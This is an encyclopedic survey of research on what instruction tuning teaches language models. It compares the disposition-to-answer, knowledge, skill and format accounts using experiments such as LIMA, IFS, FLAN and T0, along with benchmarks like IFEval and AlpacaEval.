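# Whether instruction tuning teaches a general disposition to answer questions

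## Base models, instruction tuning and the rival accounts of what is learned

Instruction tuning trains a language model to respond to requests rather than just continue text. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model. They then fine-tune it, in a much shorter round of training, on pairs of an instruction and a desired response. A few thousand varied pairs can be enough for the model to respond to requests on subjects that none of the pairs covered. Researchers disagree about why. The tuning may teach a general disposition to answer, meaning a tendency to treat an input as a request and respond to it whatever its topic. It may teach facts or skills. Or it may do little more than bring out behaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining.

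### From continuing text to answering

In an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a base model given the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". On the web, such a line can appear in a list of similar requests, where another request is a good prediction. A tuned model instead writes out ingredients and steps.

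OpenAI had this problem with GPT-3, the 2020 base model it sold commercially. Fortune (2022) reported that a customer who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get more phrases like the request. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 responding to the same prompt by digressing into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. He said GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were on a random webpage. InstructGPT, the tuned version, replied with one sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

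Base models do sometimes answer questions. In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort replies into "answer-like" and "continuation-like". If the prompt is "What if people had 40 legs?", a joke about human centipedes counts as an answer and "What if people had 3 eyes?" as a continuation. LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, gave answer-like replies to about half of the complete instructions, compared with 97% for GPT-4. The classifier is rough, however. GPT-2, a much older and weaker base model, scored 70%, which probably reflects the classifier's errors more than GPT-2's ability. Still, at least part of what tuning changes is how often a model answers, rather than whether it can answer at all.

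The training works as follows. The developer joins each instruction and its response into one string, with a marker that opens the user's turn, another that opens the assistant's, and special tokens for the beginning and end of the sequence. (The words "user" and "assistant" in the markers might themselves be a hint to the model. Hewitt and colleagues swapped them for the letters A and B, and their conclusions stood.) The model then assigns a probability to every token of the response, given the instruction and the response tokens before it. Write *x* for an instruction, *r* for its response and θ for the model's parameters. With *k* such pairs, numbered by *j*, training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

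$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta}\left(r^{(j)} \mid x^{(j)}\right)$$

The log-probability of each response is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log p_{\theta}(r \mid x)=\sum_t \log p_{\theta}(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

so each token adds its own penalty. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. The tokens of the instruction cost nothing. The model reads them, but nothing in the training pushes it to write requests of its own. Apart from that omission the loss is the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

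The end-of-sequence token counts as the last token of the response, so the model also learns when to stop. This matters because pretrained models "tend to go on and on", as Hewitt writes in the blog post of the same title. The end token does not become the most likely next token early enough, so a base model may produce a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it. For the same reason, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave their model a separate end-of-turn token without any meaning the ordinary one might have acquired in pretraining.

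Instruction tuning is often the first of several training stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT in three stages, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a second model to predict which outputs human labellers would prefer, and then used that model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A finding about InstructGPT may therefore reflect the later stages rather than instruction tuning.

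### Four accounts of what the examples teach

According to the disposition account, the examples teach the model to respond to questions on any topic. Ouyang and colleagues favoured a similar view. Their tuning data were over 96% English and contained very little about code, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which suggested to them that their models "generalize the notion of 'following instructions'". Their evidence was a handful of qualitative probes of models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a related account, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training (everything that developers do after pretraining) elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, answering questions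 would be one of the Assistant's habits, and there would be no reason for it to be limited to the training topics.

According to the topic-knowledge account, the examples used in instruction tuning teach the model facts. The model can explain tiramisu because one of the examples covered tiramisu or something close to it. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) tested this account and found that models tuned on correct facts that contradicted what they had already learned did worse than models tuned on data that agreed with it. The paper concluded that the core role of tuning may be to transfer "behavioral norms". This is evidence against new facts being the main source of the gains, but it doesn't rule out that tuning can add some.

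A third possibility is that instruction tuning teaches skill at particular tasks, such as summarising a report or carrying a calculation through several steps. This account is most plausible for large tuning sets. Hewitt and colleagues note that these tend to give better performance than small ones and can contain chains of reasoning and other behaviour that researchers think is rare in pretraining text.

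Finally, the examples may teach only a response format, meaning the layout, length and tone of an assistant's reply, and the habit of stopping when the reply is complete.

The accounts come apart when an experimenter changes the tuning data.

| Account | More examples of the same kinds | More kinds of request | A topic absent from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to answer | Answering rises early, then levels off | Helps until the model no longer ties answering to particular kinds of request | The model responds; whether the response is true depends on pretraining |
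| Topic knowledge | Gains last as long as the examples carry new facts | Helps only by covering more topics | No gain |
| Skill at particular tasks | Gains continue on those tasks, though ever more slowly | Each new kind adds its own skill | Gain if the task is familiar, none if it is new |
| Response format | A small number is enough | Matters little if the responses share one style | The trained layout appears, even where it fits badly |

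Disposition and format are the hardest pair to separate, because an ordinary tuning set teaches both at once. To separate them better, researchers could use a deliberately bad tuning set, such as one containing only poems written from their titles, and then ask the model for a tiramisu recipe. The model should reply in verse if it learned a format, and with an ordinary recipe if it learned to answer. Hewitt and colleagues remark that, intuitively, such single-task fine-tuning should either produce the trained behaviour on every input or break the model, making its output unpredictable.

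The four accounts are compatible, since one training run could do all of these things in different proportions. The proportions an experimenter sees will depend on the test. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for selecting a good subset of a tuning set. The subsets improved scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set still scored higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit requirements. Whether careful selection appears to beat quantity therefore depends on which of these tests an experimenter uses.

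### Answering, compliance and correctness

It helps to distinguish whether a model responds at all, whether the response meets the stated requirements, and whether it is true. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example prompt about who built the first artificial ice rink. The response must give the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. A model that writes 600 words crediting Thomas Edison with a rink in Paris has treated the prompt as a question and answered it, but the answer is too long, omits the year and is false. A 300-word version with a year added would meet the requirements but still be false. A base model that writes "Who built the first roller coaster?" has not answered, but a program that only counts words would pass its output because it is well under the limit.

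IFEval, the benchmark that the prompt comes from, is such a program and measures compliance. Its 541 prompts contain 25 kinds of instruction that a short script can verify, such as a word count, a required keyword, a ban on commas or output in a given data format. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the script removes bold type or an opening line like "Sure, here it is:". In 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement in 77% of the prompts under strict scoring. *LIFT* (2026), which proposes a successor, lists IFEval as a test of style with no constraints on content.

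High scores on IFEval have also become less informative. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reported that models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%. On 58 new kinds of constraint that they wrote, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, scored below 50%. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates.

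The same work contains the clearest case of a model scoring well on one measure and badly on others. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning with a reward only for satisfying constraints. It reached 87.8% on IFEval, but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole responses, and 15.3% on a set of grade-school maths problems. They attribute the low scores to the lack of any other post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Olmo3-7B with random weights and no pretraining could still reach 26.6% on IFEval after adaptation. This is presumably because meaningless text can also satisfy some constraints, such as avoiding commas.

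AlpacaEval instead compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's response. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. The judge favours long responses. The win rate of one version of GPT-4 rose from 22.9% when the prompt asked for brevity to 64.3% when it asked for detail. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression of the judge's preferences on the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range of that GPT-4 version's win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

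A win rate combines answering, compliance and correctness into one preference, and it means little unless the opponent is named. Alpaca-7B, an early tuned model that does answer, wins 5.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after the length correction. In experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, the base model OLMo-7B wins 4.7% against its own tuned counterpart. These rates are similar, but Alpaca loses because GPT-4 Turbo's responses are far better, while OLMo loses mostly because its output isn't a response. Hewitt and colleagues' rule of thumb for comparisons with a tuned counterpart is that typical base-model output has a win rate in the low single digits, and reasonable responses bring a model above about 10%.

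Knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, measure whether a model is correct but barely measure whether it tends to answer questions, because it can pick the right option without any conversational habit. AlShikh and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which someone must find out which of several hidden models are tuned. Tuned and untuned models could have much the same knowledge scores, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to chat with them. Human raters can record all three properties separately. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark whether an output failed at the task, whether it satisfied a stated constraint and whether it made things up. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on all three measures, so in that case the properties improved together.

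### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the argument since 2023 has been about a claim in the LIMA paper that is bolder than the disposition account. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text comes in many formats, such as forum quarrels, lists of requests, and questions followed by careful replies. On this view, tuning selects the formats that suit an assistant. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and they trained a model on 1,000 examples to test this.

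OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had come close to the same idea a year earlier. It described InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. A small budget limits how much training can teach, but it could still teach the model something new.

The disposition account requires only that the tendency to respond be general. It is compatible with any view of where facts and skills come from. Suppose a developer tunes a base model on 100,000 worked solutions in mathematics, and the model afterwards answers questions on every subject and is also much better at mathematics. This result would be consistent with the disposition account, but it would be evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis unless the tuning had only improved access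 to an ability the base model already had.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the superficial alignment hypothesis never defines "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Critics took the hypothesis to imply that a little tuning should bring a model to its best performance, showed that many tasks need much more, and called the hypothesis incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead consider the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that pretrained weights make this length small for many tasks that would otherwise be hard. This version is easier to test than the original but weaker, since it no longer implies that performance should level off early.

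Researchers can partly check whether a gain in correctness reflects new knowledge by examining a model's internal states. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this with simple classifiers called probes, comparing six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. For statements with and without a negation, the probes recovered the truth at or near ceiling in every model, but the answers of several base models did not use this information. Post-training repaired those answers, so correctness rose even though the information was already there. When the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, although the probes still distinguished the two well. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis as far as the representation of the text is concerned. But the changes were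 in the early and middle layers of the networks, and they altered which answer the model gave, which is more than "format" ordinarily covers.

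## Experiments that vary the number of examples

If instruction tuning teaches a general disposition to answer, performance should plateau early as the tuning set grows, but if it teaches skills, performance should keep improving. Experiments have found both patterns, sometimes with the same models, and much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to score.

### LIMA's thousand examples

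Zhou and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis with LIMA, a version of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They wanted varied prompts but responses in a single style, that of a helpful assistant.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
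| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The set is small, but the researchers selected its examples carefully. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they took high-scoring questions whose top answer scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, they used the article's title as the prompt and its text as the response. In many of the answers they wrote themselves, they acknowledged the question before answering it.

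LIMA's training also repeated each example, making 15 passes over the data. The researchers picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. They couldn't rely on the usual automatic measure, how well the model predicts held-out text, because those predictions got worse as the responses got better.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those from the April 2023 versions of five other systems. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

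The fifth system was Alpaca 65B, the same base model tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA. The two training sets differ in quality as well as size, so this preference doesn't show that a thousand examples are better than 52,000. The comparison also left out the untuned LLaMA 65B and any version tuned on fewer examples, such as 100, so it shows that a thousand examples can be enough for a competitive chatbot, but not how much those examples contributed.

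Zhou and colleagues also claim that LIMA generalises well to tasks absent from its training data, but their evidence is weak. They graded 50 responses by hand and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, 25 of them excellently. But for 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set contained an example with a related format, such as a request for advice or for a letter. They added 13 prompts to the remaining seven to make 20 without a related example. LIMA failed on four of these 20, or 20%, compared with 12% of the original 50. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers who wrote the test prompts had been in significant contact with those who wrote the training prompts, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

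Those grades measure compliance, and the published samples are more encouraging on the narrower question of whether LIMA answers at all. The training set had nothing like a request to order a large pizza from Domino's, but LIMA responded to one with a placeholder for a link and an explanation of how to choose toppings, and said it could not place the order itself. LIMA sometimes answered when it should have refused. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it gave advice on dosage. Its training set included 13 examples of the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

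### What happened when the researchers changed LIMA's data

To study quantity by itself, Zhou and colleagues switched to the 7B version of LLaMA and tuned it on larger and larger samples of filtered Stack Exchange data. The largest sample was 16 times the size of the smallest. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6, and the average grade stayed about the same.

This plateau can't show how many examples the model needed before it began answering questions. The researchers found 7B training more stable with at least 2,000 examples and used sets of that size or larger in these experiments, and by that point the model presumably already answers. The grading criteria also limit what the plateau shows. They cover whether a response is relevant, clear, complete and well organised, and reserve the top grade for text with headings or lists. They don't cover accuracy, so a model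 that became more accurate with more data could have received the same grade throughout.

Changing the source of the data did make a difference. With 2,000 examples from each source, the model tuned on Stack Exchange performed significantly better than the one tuned on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledge that the sources may differ in other ways. For example, the wikiHow responses in LIMA's own training set are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the average grade by half a point.

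LIMA's training examples were all single exchanges, so the researchers also tested the model in ten live conversations. The model could refer back to earlier turns, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns, and in six of the conversations it failed within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Ten conversations are a small sample, but the drop in failures is large, and 30 dialogues are too few to have taught a model much about conversation. This is therefore fairly good evidence that pretraining had supplied most of the ability.

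An even smaller addition helped LIMA follow instructions about the layout of an answer. In preliminary experiments, the model answered many questions well but often ignored such instructions. The researchers added six examples with layout requirements, including a product page with three named parts. When asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five specified elements, the earlier version wrote a fluent plan for an invented café under its own headings. The new version went through the requested elements in order, although none of the six examples was a marketing plan. The paper shows only two such comparisons, so the evidence is largely anecdotal.

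Still, the six examples and the 30 dialogues both suggest that the original thousand examples produced a model that responded to almost anything but did not do what the prompt specified as consistently. Adding a few examples of the missing kind helped, while adding more of the original kind probably would not have. This fits the idea that tuning brings out abilities the model already has, but it also suggests that these abilities emerge separately, and that models learn to answer before they learn to do what the prompt specifies.

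### A score for answering alone

None of LIMA's measures isolates answering. The classifier that AlShikh and colleagues trained to tell answer-like from continuation-like replies does, and they used it to define an Instruction Following Score (IFS). To make its training data, they joined each instruction to its response and cut the combined text at different points. A cut exactly between the two gives a proper answer. A cut inside the instruction leaves a fragment such as "What if", followed by text that merely completes the question. The classifier reached 97% accuracy on validation data. The score is then

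$$\text{IFS}=\frac{N_{\text{answer}}}{N_{\text{answer}}+N_{\text{continuation}}}$$

where each *N* counts a model's responses of that type to a fixed list of instructions. About half of the instructions are fragments, and the right reaction to a fragment is to ask for the rest. Whether an answer is true or useful makes no difference to the score.

They tracked this score while tuning LLaMA 7B and 13B on about 410,000 examples. It levelled off at 0.90 to 0.95 after roughly 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data. Part of that rise may not have needed training, because adding a short suffix that announces a response raised the untuned 7B model's score from 0.34 to 0.75, and the tuning runs used the same kind of prompt.

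AlShikh and colleagues' figure of 8,000 counts the examples presented during a single run, so it isn't a minimum size for a tuning set. LIMA went through its 1,000 examples between five and ten times, which makes 5,000 to 10,000 presentations. The two results therefore roughly agree, though this may be a coincidence, given the differences in models and data.

Other behaviour kept changing after the score levelled off. The researchers asked 100 questions about preferences, such as whether cats or dogs are the ultimate pet, and measured how often the model laid out the options or declined to choose. Most of the change on this test came after 8,000 examples. The researchers call the early phase "format-infusion" and the later one "knowledge-infusion". "Knowledge-infusion" is too strong a name, since declining to choose between cats and dogs is a way of answering and involves no new knowledge.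 But the experiment does show that a model's answers can keep changing long after it has learned to answer.

### Gains that continue with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged LIMA's plateau most directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until the data ran out. They usually tested each model on the task they had trained it for. For mathematics they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. "Multihop" questions require two facts in sequence, such as who played a role in a film and then what government post that person held.

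They found that performance followed a power law,

$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

where *P* is the score in per cent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. The exponent 1/*b* gives the rate of return: each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 10 to the power 1/*b*. Converted from the published values of *b*, the exponents for the smaller models are as follows.

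| Task | Examples available | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,500 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Multihop questions | 2,700 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Coding | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Instruction following, data with many constraints | 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Instruction following, general data | 15,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The fitted curve for Llama-3-8B in mathematics rises from about 36% at 100 examples to 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, a large gain well beyond the point at which LIMA's curve was flat. In coding, the same model gains much less, from about 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000. Llama-3-70B follows the same kind of curve from a higher starting point.

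The shape of the curves is less certain than their direction. Each fit uses only a few data sizes, and a logarithmic curve might describe the points about as well. A power law also can't hold indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. But the scores clearly keep rising past a thousand examples, especially in mathematics.

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of Llama-3 models by type of error. The tuning data taught a fixed layout, a series of sub-questions and answers followed by the final result. Errors in this layout stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. So learning the format was superficial in the sense the hypothesis describes, but improving at reasoning was not.

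They also tuned Llama-3-8B once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on 1,000 task-specific examples. They scored both models for accuracy, then had GPT-4o choose between their responses.

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

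In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA-tuned model, which wrote in a chatbot's style but was wrong six times out of seven. The judge had been given the LIMA paper's instructions to choose the answer that better satisfies the user. This is a serious problem for using such preferences as evidence about capabilities, and it affects LIMA's claims about knowledge more than its claim about format. The problem does not extend to every task, since the judge's preference agreed with the accuracy scores on multihop questions.

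Another experiment separates readiness to answer from practice at a task. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote multihop questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff and put a description of the event in the prompt. The base model got 34% right, a version tuned on LIMA's data got 48%, and one tuned on older multihop questions got 71%. So some of the improvement probably came from general chatbot tuning, and more of it from practice with this kind of reasoning.

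Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". This seems right as a criticism of the claim that a small number of examples saturates performance. It is harder to say whether the extra examples create an ability or make an existing one more reliable, because accuracy would rise in both cases. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length, partly in reply to this kind of criticism.

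### Two curves from the same models

A comparison by Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, largely rules out the possibility that LIMA's plateau and the power laws reflect differences between the models or the training methods. They tuned LLaMA models on chat logs, maths solutions and code, using from 1/256 of the data to all of it. They measured mathematics with GSM8K and general helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which a model judges two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale. When they mixed the three kinds of data, LLaMA-7B scored as follows.

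| Examples in the mixed set | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 844 | 4.41 | 14.8% |
| 3,376 | 5.24 | 25.8% |
| 13,512 | 5.52 | 33.0% |

Helpfulness and maths accuracy both improve more slowly as examples are added, but helpfulness slows sooner. From the second row to the third, helpfulness rises by 5%, while maths accuracy rises by more than 25%. Dong and colleagues report that, with the chat data alone, general ability emerges at around 1,000 examples and improves only slowly after that.

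With maths data alone, LLaMA-7B went from 12.7% at 430 examples to 35.9% at 6,883 and 49.1% at 110,142. With all 86,060 chat examples and no maths set, it reached only 11.1%. So tens of thousands of conversations, more than enough to make a model answer, did less for its arithmetic than 430 worked solutions. (The maths set contains only about 7,500 different problems, with many solutions to each, so much of the later gain came from seeing new routes to the same answers.)

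The results for LIMA and the power laws are therefore compatible, because they measure different things. As examples are added, answering and the general quality of chat responses plateau early, while accuracy on particular tasks keeps improving for much longer. This difference remains when the model and the training data are the same.

Not every ability fits neatly into these two groups. In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tuned Chinese models on between 1 and 1,000 examples of each of ten abilities. Code generation, biology and history kept improving, creative writing levelled off early, and ethics and role-play hardly changed. For open-ended tasks, however, the score recorded only whether the model gave a correct response a higher probability than deliberately corrupted ones, without having the model write a response.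 A model whose score stayed flat got no better at recognising a good response, but it might still have become much more likely to produce one.

### Tuning-set size in work from 2025 and 2026

LLaMA is now an old model, but the largest recent study of tuning-set size partly supports the early findings. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. For three of the base models (OLMo, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp), they compared tuning on 1,000 examples with tuning on 20,000 from the same sources. The larger sets did not consistently improve accuracy across tests that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

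The most likely reason this appears to contradict the power laws is that the two studies made different comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that accuracy on such tests rose, mostly tested models on the task they had been trained on. Harada and colleagues tested every model on every task, and 20,000 coding examples may do little for questions about history. A gain on one matching test could easily be lost in an overall verdict of "no consistent advantage". Harada and colleagues also found that tuning worked better when the base model could already predict the training text well. That fits the view that tuning mostly draws on what pretraining supplied, though it is only a correlation.

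In this study, LIMA's examples brought smaller gains than equally sized samples from Alpaca or from UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) gives a reason for caution about such rankings. It compares Llama-2-7B models trained on LIMA's data with ones trained on the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca, a set that earlier researchers had found better than both LIMA and the whole of Alpaca. The comparison was conclusive on all three evaluation sets only under some training settings. The success of the longest examples also suggests that LIMA's careful curation was unnecessary, although judges' preference for long responses may explain some of that success.

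Even fewer examples can be enough for more recent models. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, chose 100 examples from Alpaca according to which internal features of a language model they activated. Qwen3 8B tuned on these 100 examples beat the same model tuned on all of Alpaca by 1.59 points on a combined measure of win rate and benchmark performance. The full set still gave the better benchmark score, so the smaller set must have won on judged quality. The older experiments found the same split, but this tuning set was a tenth the size of LIMA's.

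Studies of particular skills on current models mostly find a large initial gain followed by slower improvement. *Vela* (2026) describes tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on data about user behaviour. The first 4,700 examples raised its score on a matching benchmark from 51.5 to 59.2, and increasing the number to 75,000 raised it only to 63.0. Between those two sizes, its average score on general tests outside the training topics also rose, from 55.8 to 58.2. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), tripling the number of examples improved predictions on held-out data in every experiment with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The size of the improvement depended mostly on the dataset and much less on model size.

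Performance can also plateau early when a model learns a specific skill, so an early plateau doesn't prove that the model has merely learned to answer. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to extract the points on which texts overlap or conflict, and most of the gain came from the first 10% to 25% of the training data. Researchers who see an early plateau therefore still need a separate measure of answering to know what the model has learned. Performance can even fall as examples are added. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3 models tuned on questions testing their knowledge did best with only 240 examples, and often did significantly worse with more.

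LIMA's design did not separate the number of examples from the number of times a model sees them. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the two for long written reasoning, holding the total amount of training constant. Olmo3-7B averaged 10.6% on hard maths and science questions after seeing 6,400 examples once, and 26.1% after seeing 400 examples 16 times. But on the narrow business tasks that O'Neill and colleagues studied, training for more than about two passes weakened the models' general instruction following without improving quality. Whether a thousand examples are enough therefore depends on the task and on how long the training runs.

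Popular models are still often trained on hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, according to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Large sets make sense if developers want models to have many skills as well as a readiness to answer. The researchers selected sets of up to 2.5 million examples and found that many methods designed for choosing small sets did worse than random selection at this scale.

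They also showed that results can differ widely even when the number of examples is the same. Llama-2-7B solved 17% of GSM8K problems after tuning on 10,000 randomly sampled examples, and 34% after tuning on 10,000 chosen for their similarity to such problems. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) argues more generally that the gains depend on how broad a range the instructions cover and how much information each one adds. On that view, more examples help mainly when they add something new to the set.

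## Experiments that vary the diversity of the instructions

If extra examples help mainly by adding something new, new kinds of request should help more than further examples of the old kinds. LIMA's comparison of Stack Exchange with wikiHow suggested this, but the two sources differed in more than variety. Other researchers have deliberately varied the diversity of instructions, and nearly all found that more diversity improves performance on unfamiliar tasks. However, few separately measured whether the model responded at all, so their results are better evidence about skill at new tasks than about the disposition to answer.

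### Removing a whole type of task from training

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested how a tuned model handles unfamiliar requests by removing whole types of task from its training data. They sorted 62 existing text datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its entries into instructions. To test a model on inference, they tuned it on all the other clusters except paraphrasing, which was too similar to inference. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested and called these models FLAN. This is a stricter test than removing single datasets, because the model can't have practised the same task on other sentences.

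The base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters. Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021) reports that tuning improved on zero-shot prompting, which gives no worked examples, in 21 of 25 tasks.

The scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, are especially informative. LaMDA-PT got 18.4% right with no examples in the prompt and 55.1% with ten. FLAN got 55.0% with no examples, although this version's training included no tasks that required answering from memory. Ten examples can't have taught LaMDA-PT much trivia, so it must already have had most of the facts. Tuning on other tasks brought them out about as well as the ten examples did. (FLAN had practised answering questions about a given passage, so the question format was not new to it.)

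FLAN did much worse on tasks where the model has to finish an incomplete sentence. It beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such tasks, which tested common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to. A base model already continues sentences, so a disposition to answer should add little on these tasks. Both results fit the disposition account.

Training on many tasks was not enough without the instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, the average score on four held-out task clusters was 37.3, compared with 55.2 when they included instructions. A large drop is not surprising, though, because the models had learned to guess the task from the input, and the researchers then tested them with instructions they had never seen.

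The benefit also depended on model size. Tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity, leaving none for following instructions in general. Small models can't all have this limit, since later researchers got good results from tuning models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

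### More tasks or more examples of each task

Wei and colleagues next varied the number of task clusters in FLAN's training data from one to seven. Average performance on three held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Each new cluster also brought new datasets, so they ran a second comparison with the number of clusters fixed. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance by almost 10%. Using ten differently worded templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference.

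Wording did matter for T0, a model that other researchers tuned in much the same way. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of eleven held-out datasets. T0's prompts were more varied than FLAN's. One, for example, was written as if by a website administrator asking whether to merge two users' questions. The median score also rose on all five held-out datasets when the number of training datasets increased from 39 to 49, and again when it increased to 55.

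T0 improved at both 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, although FLAN's results implied that models of these sizes would benefit little or not at all. T0's developers suggest two possible reasons. Its base model, T5, had a different architecture and had learned by filling in missing text, which may have been better preparation. The more varied prompts may also have helped.

T0's scores don't measure whether it became more willing to answer. For questions with fixed options, the researchers took whichever option the model gave the highest probability, so it never had to write a response.

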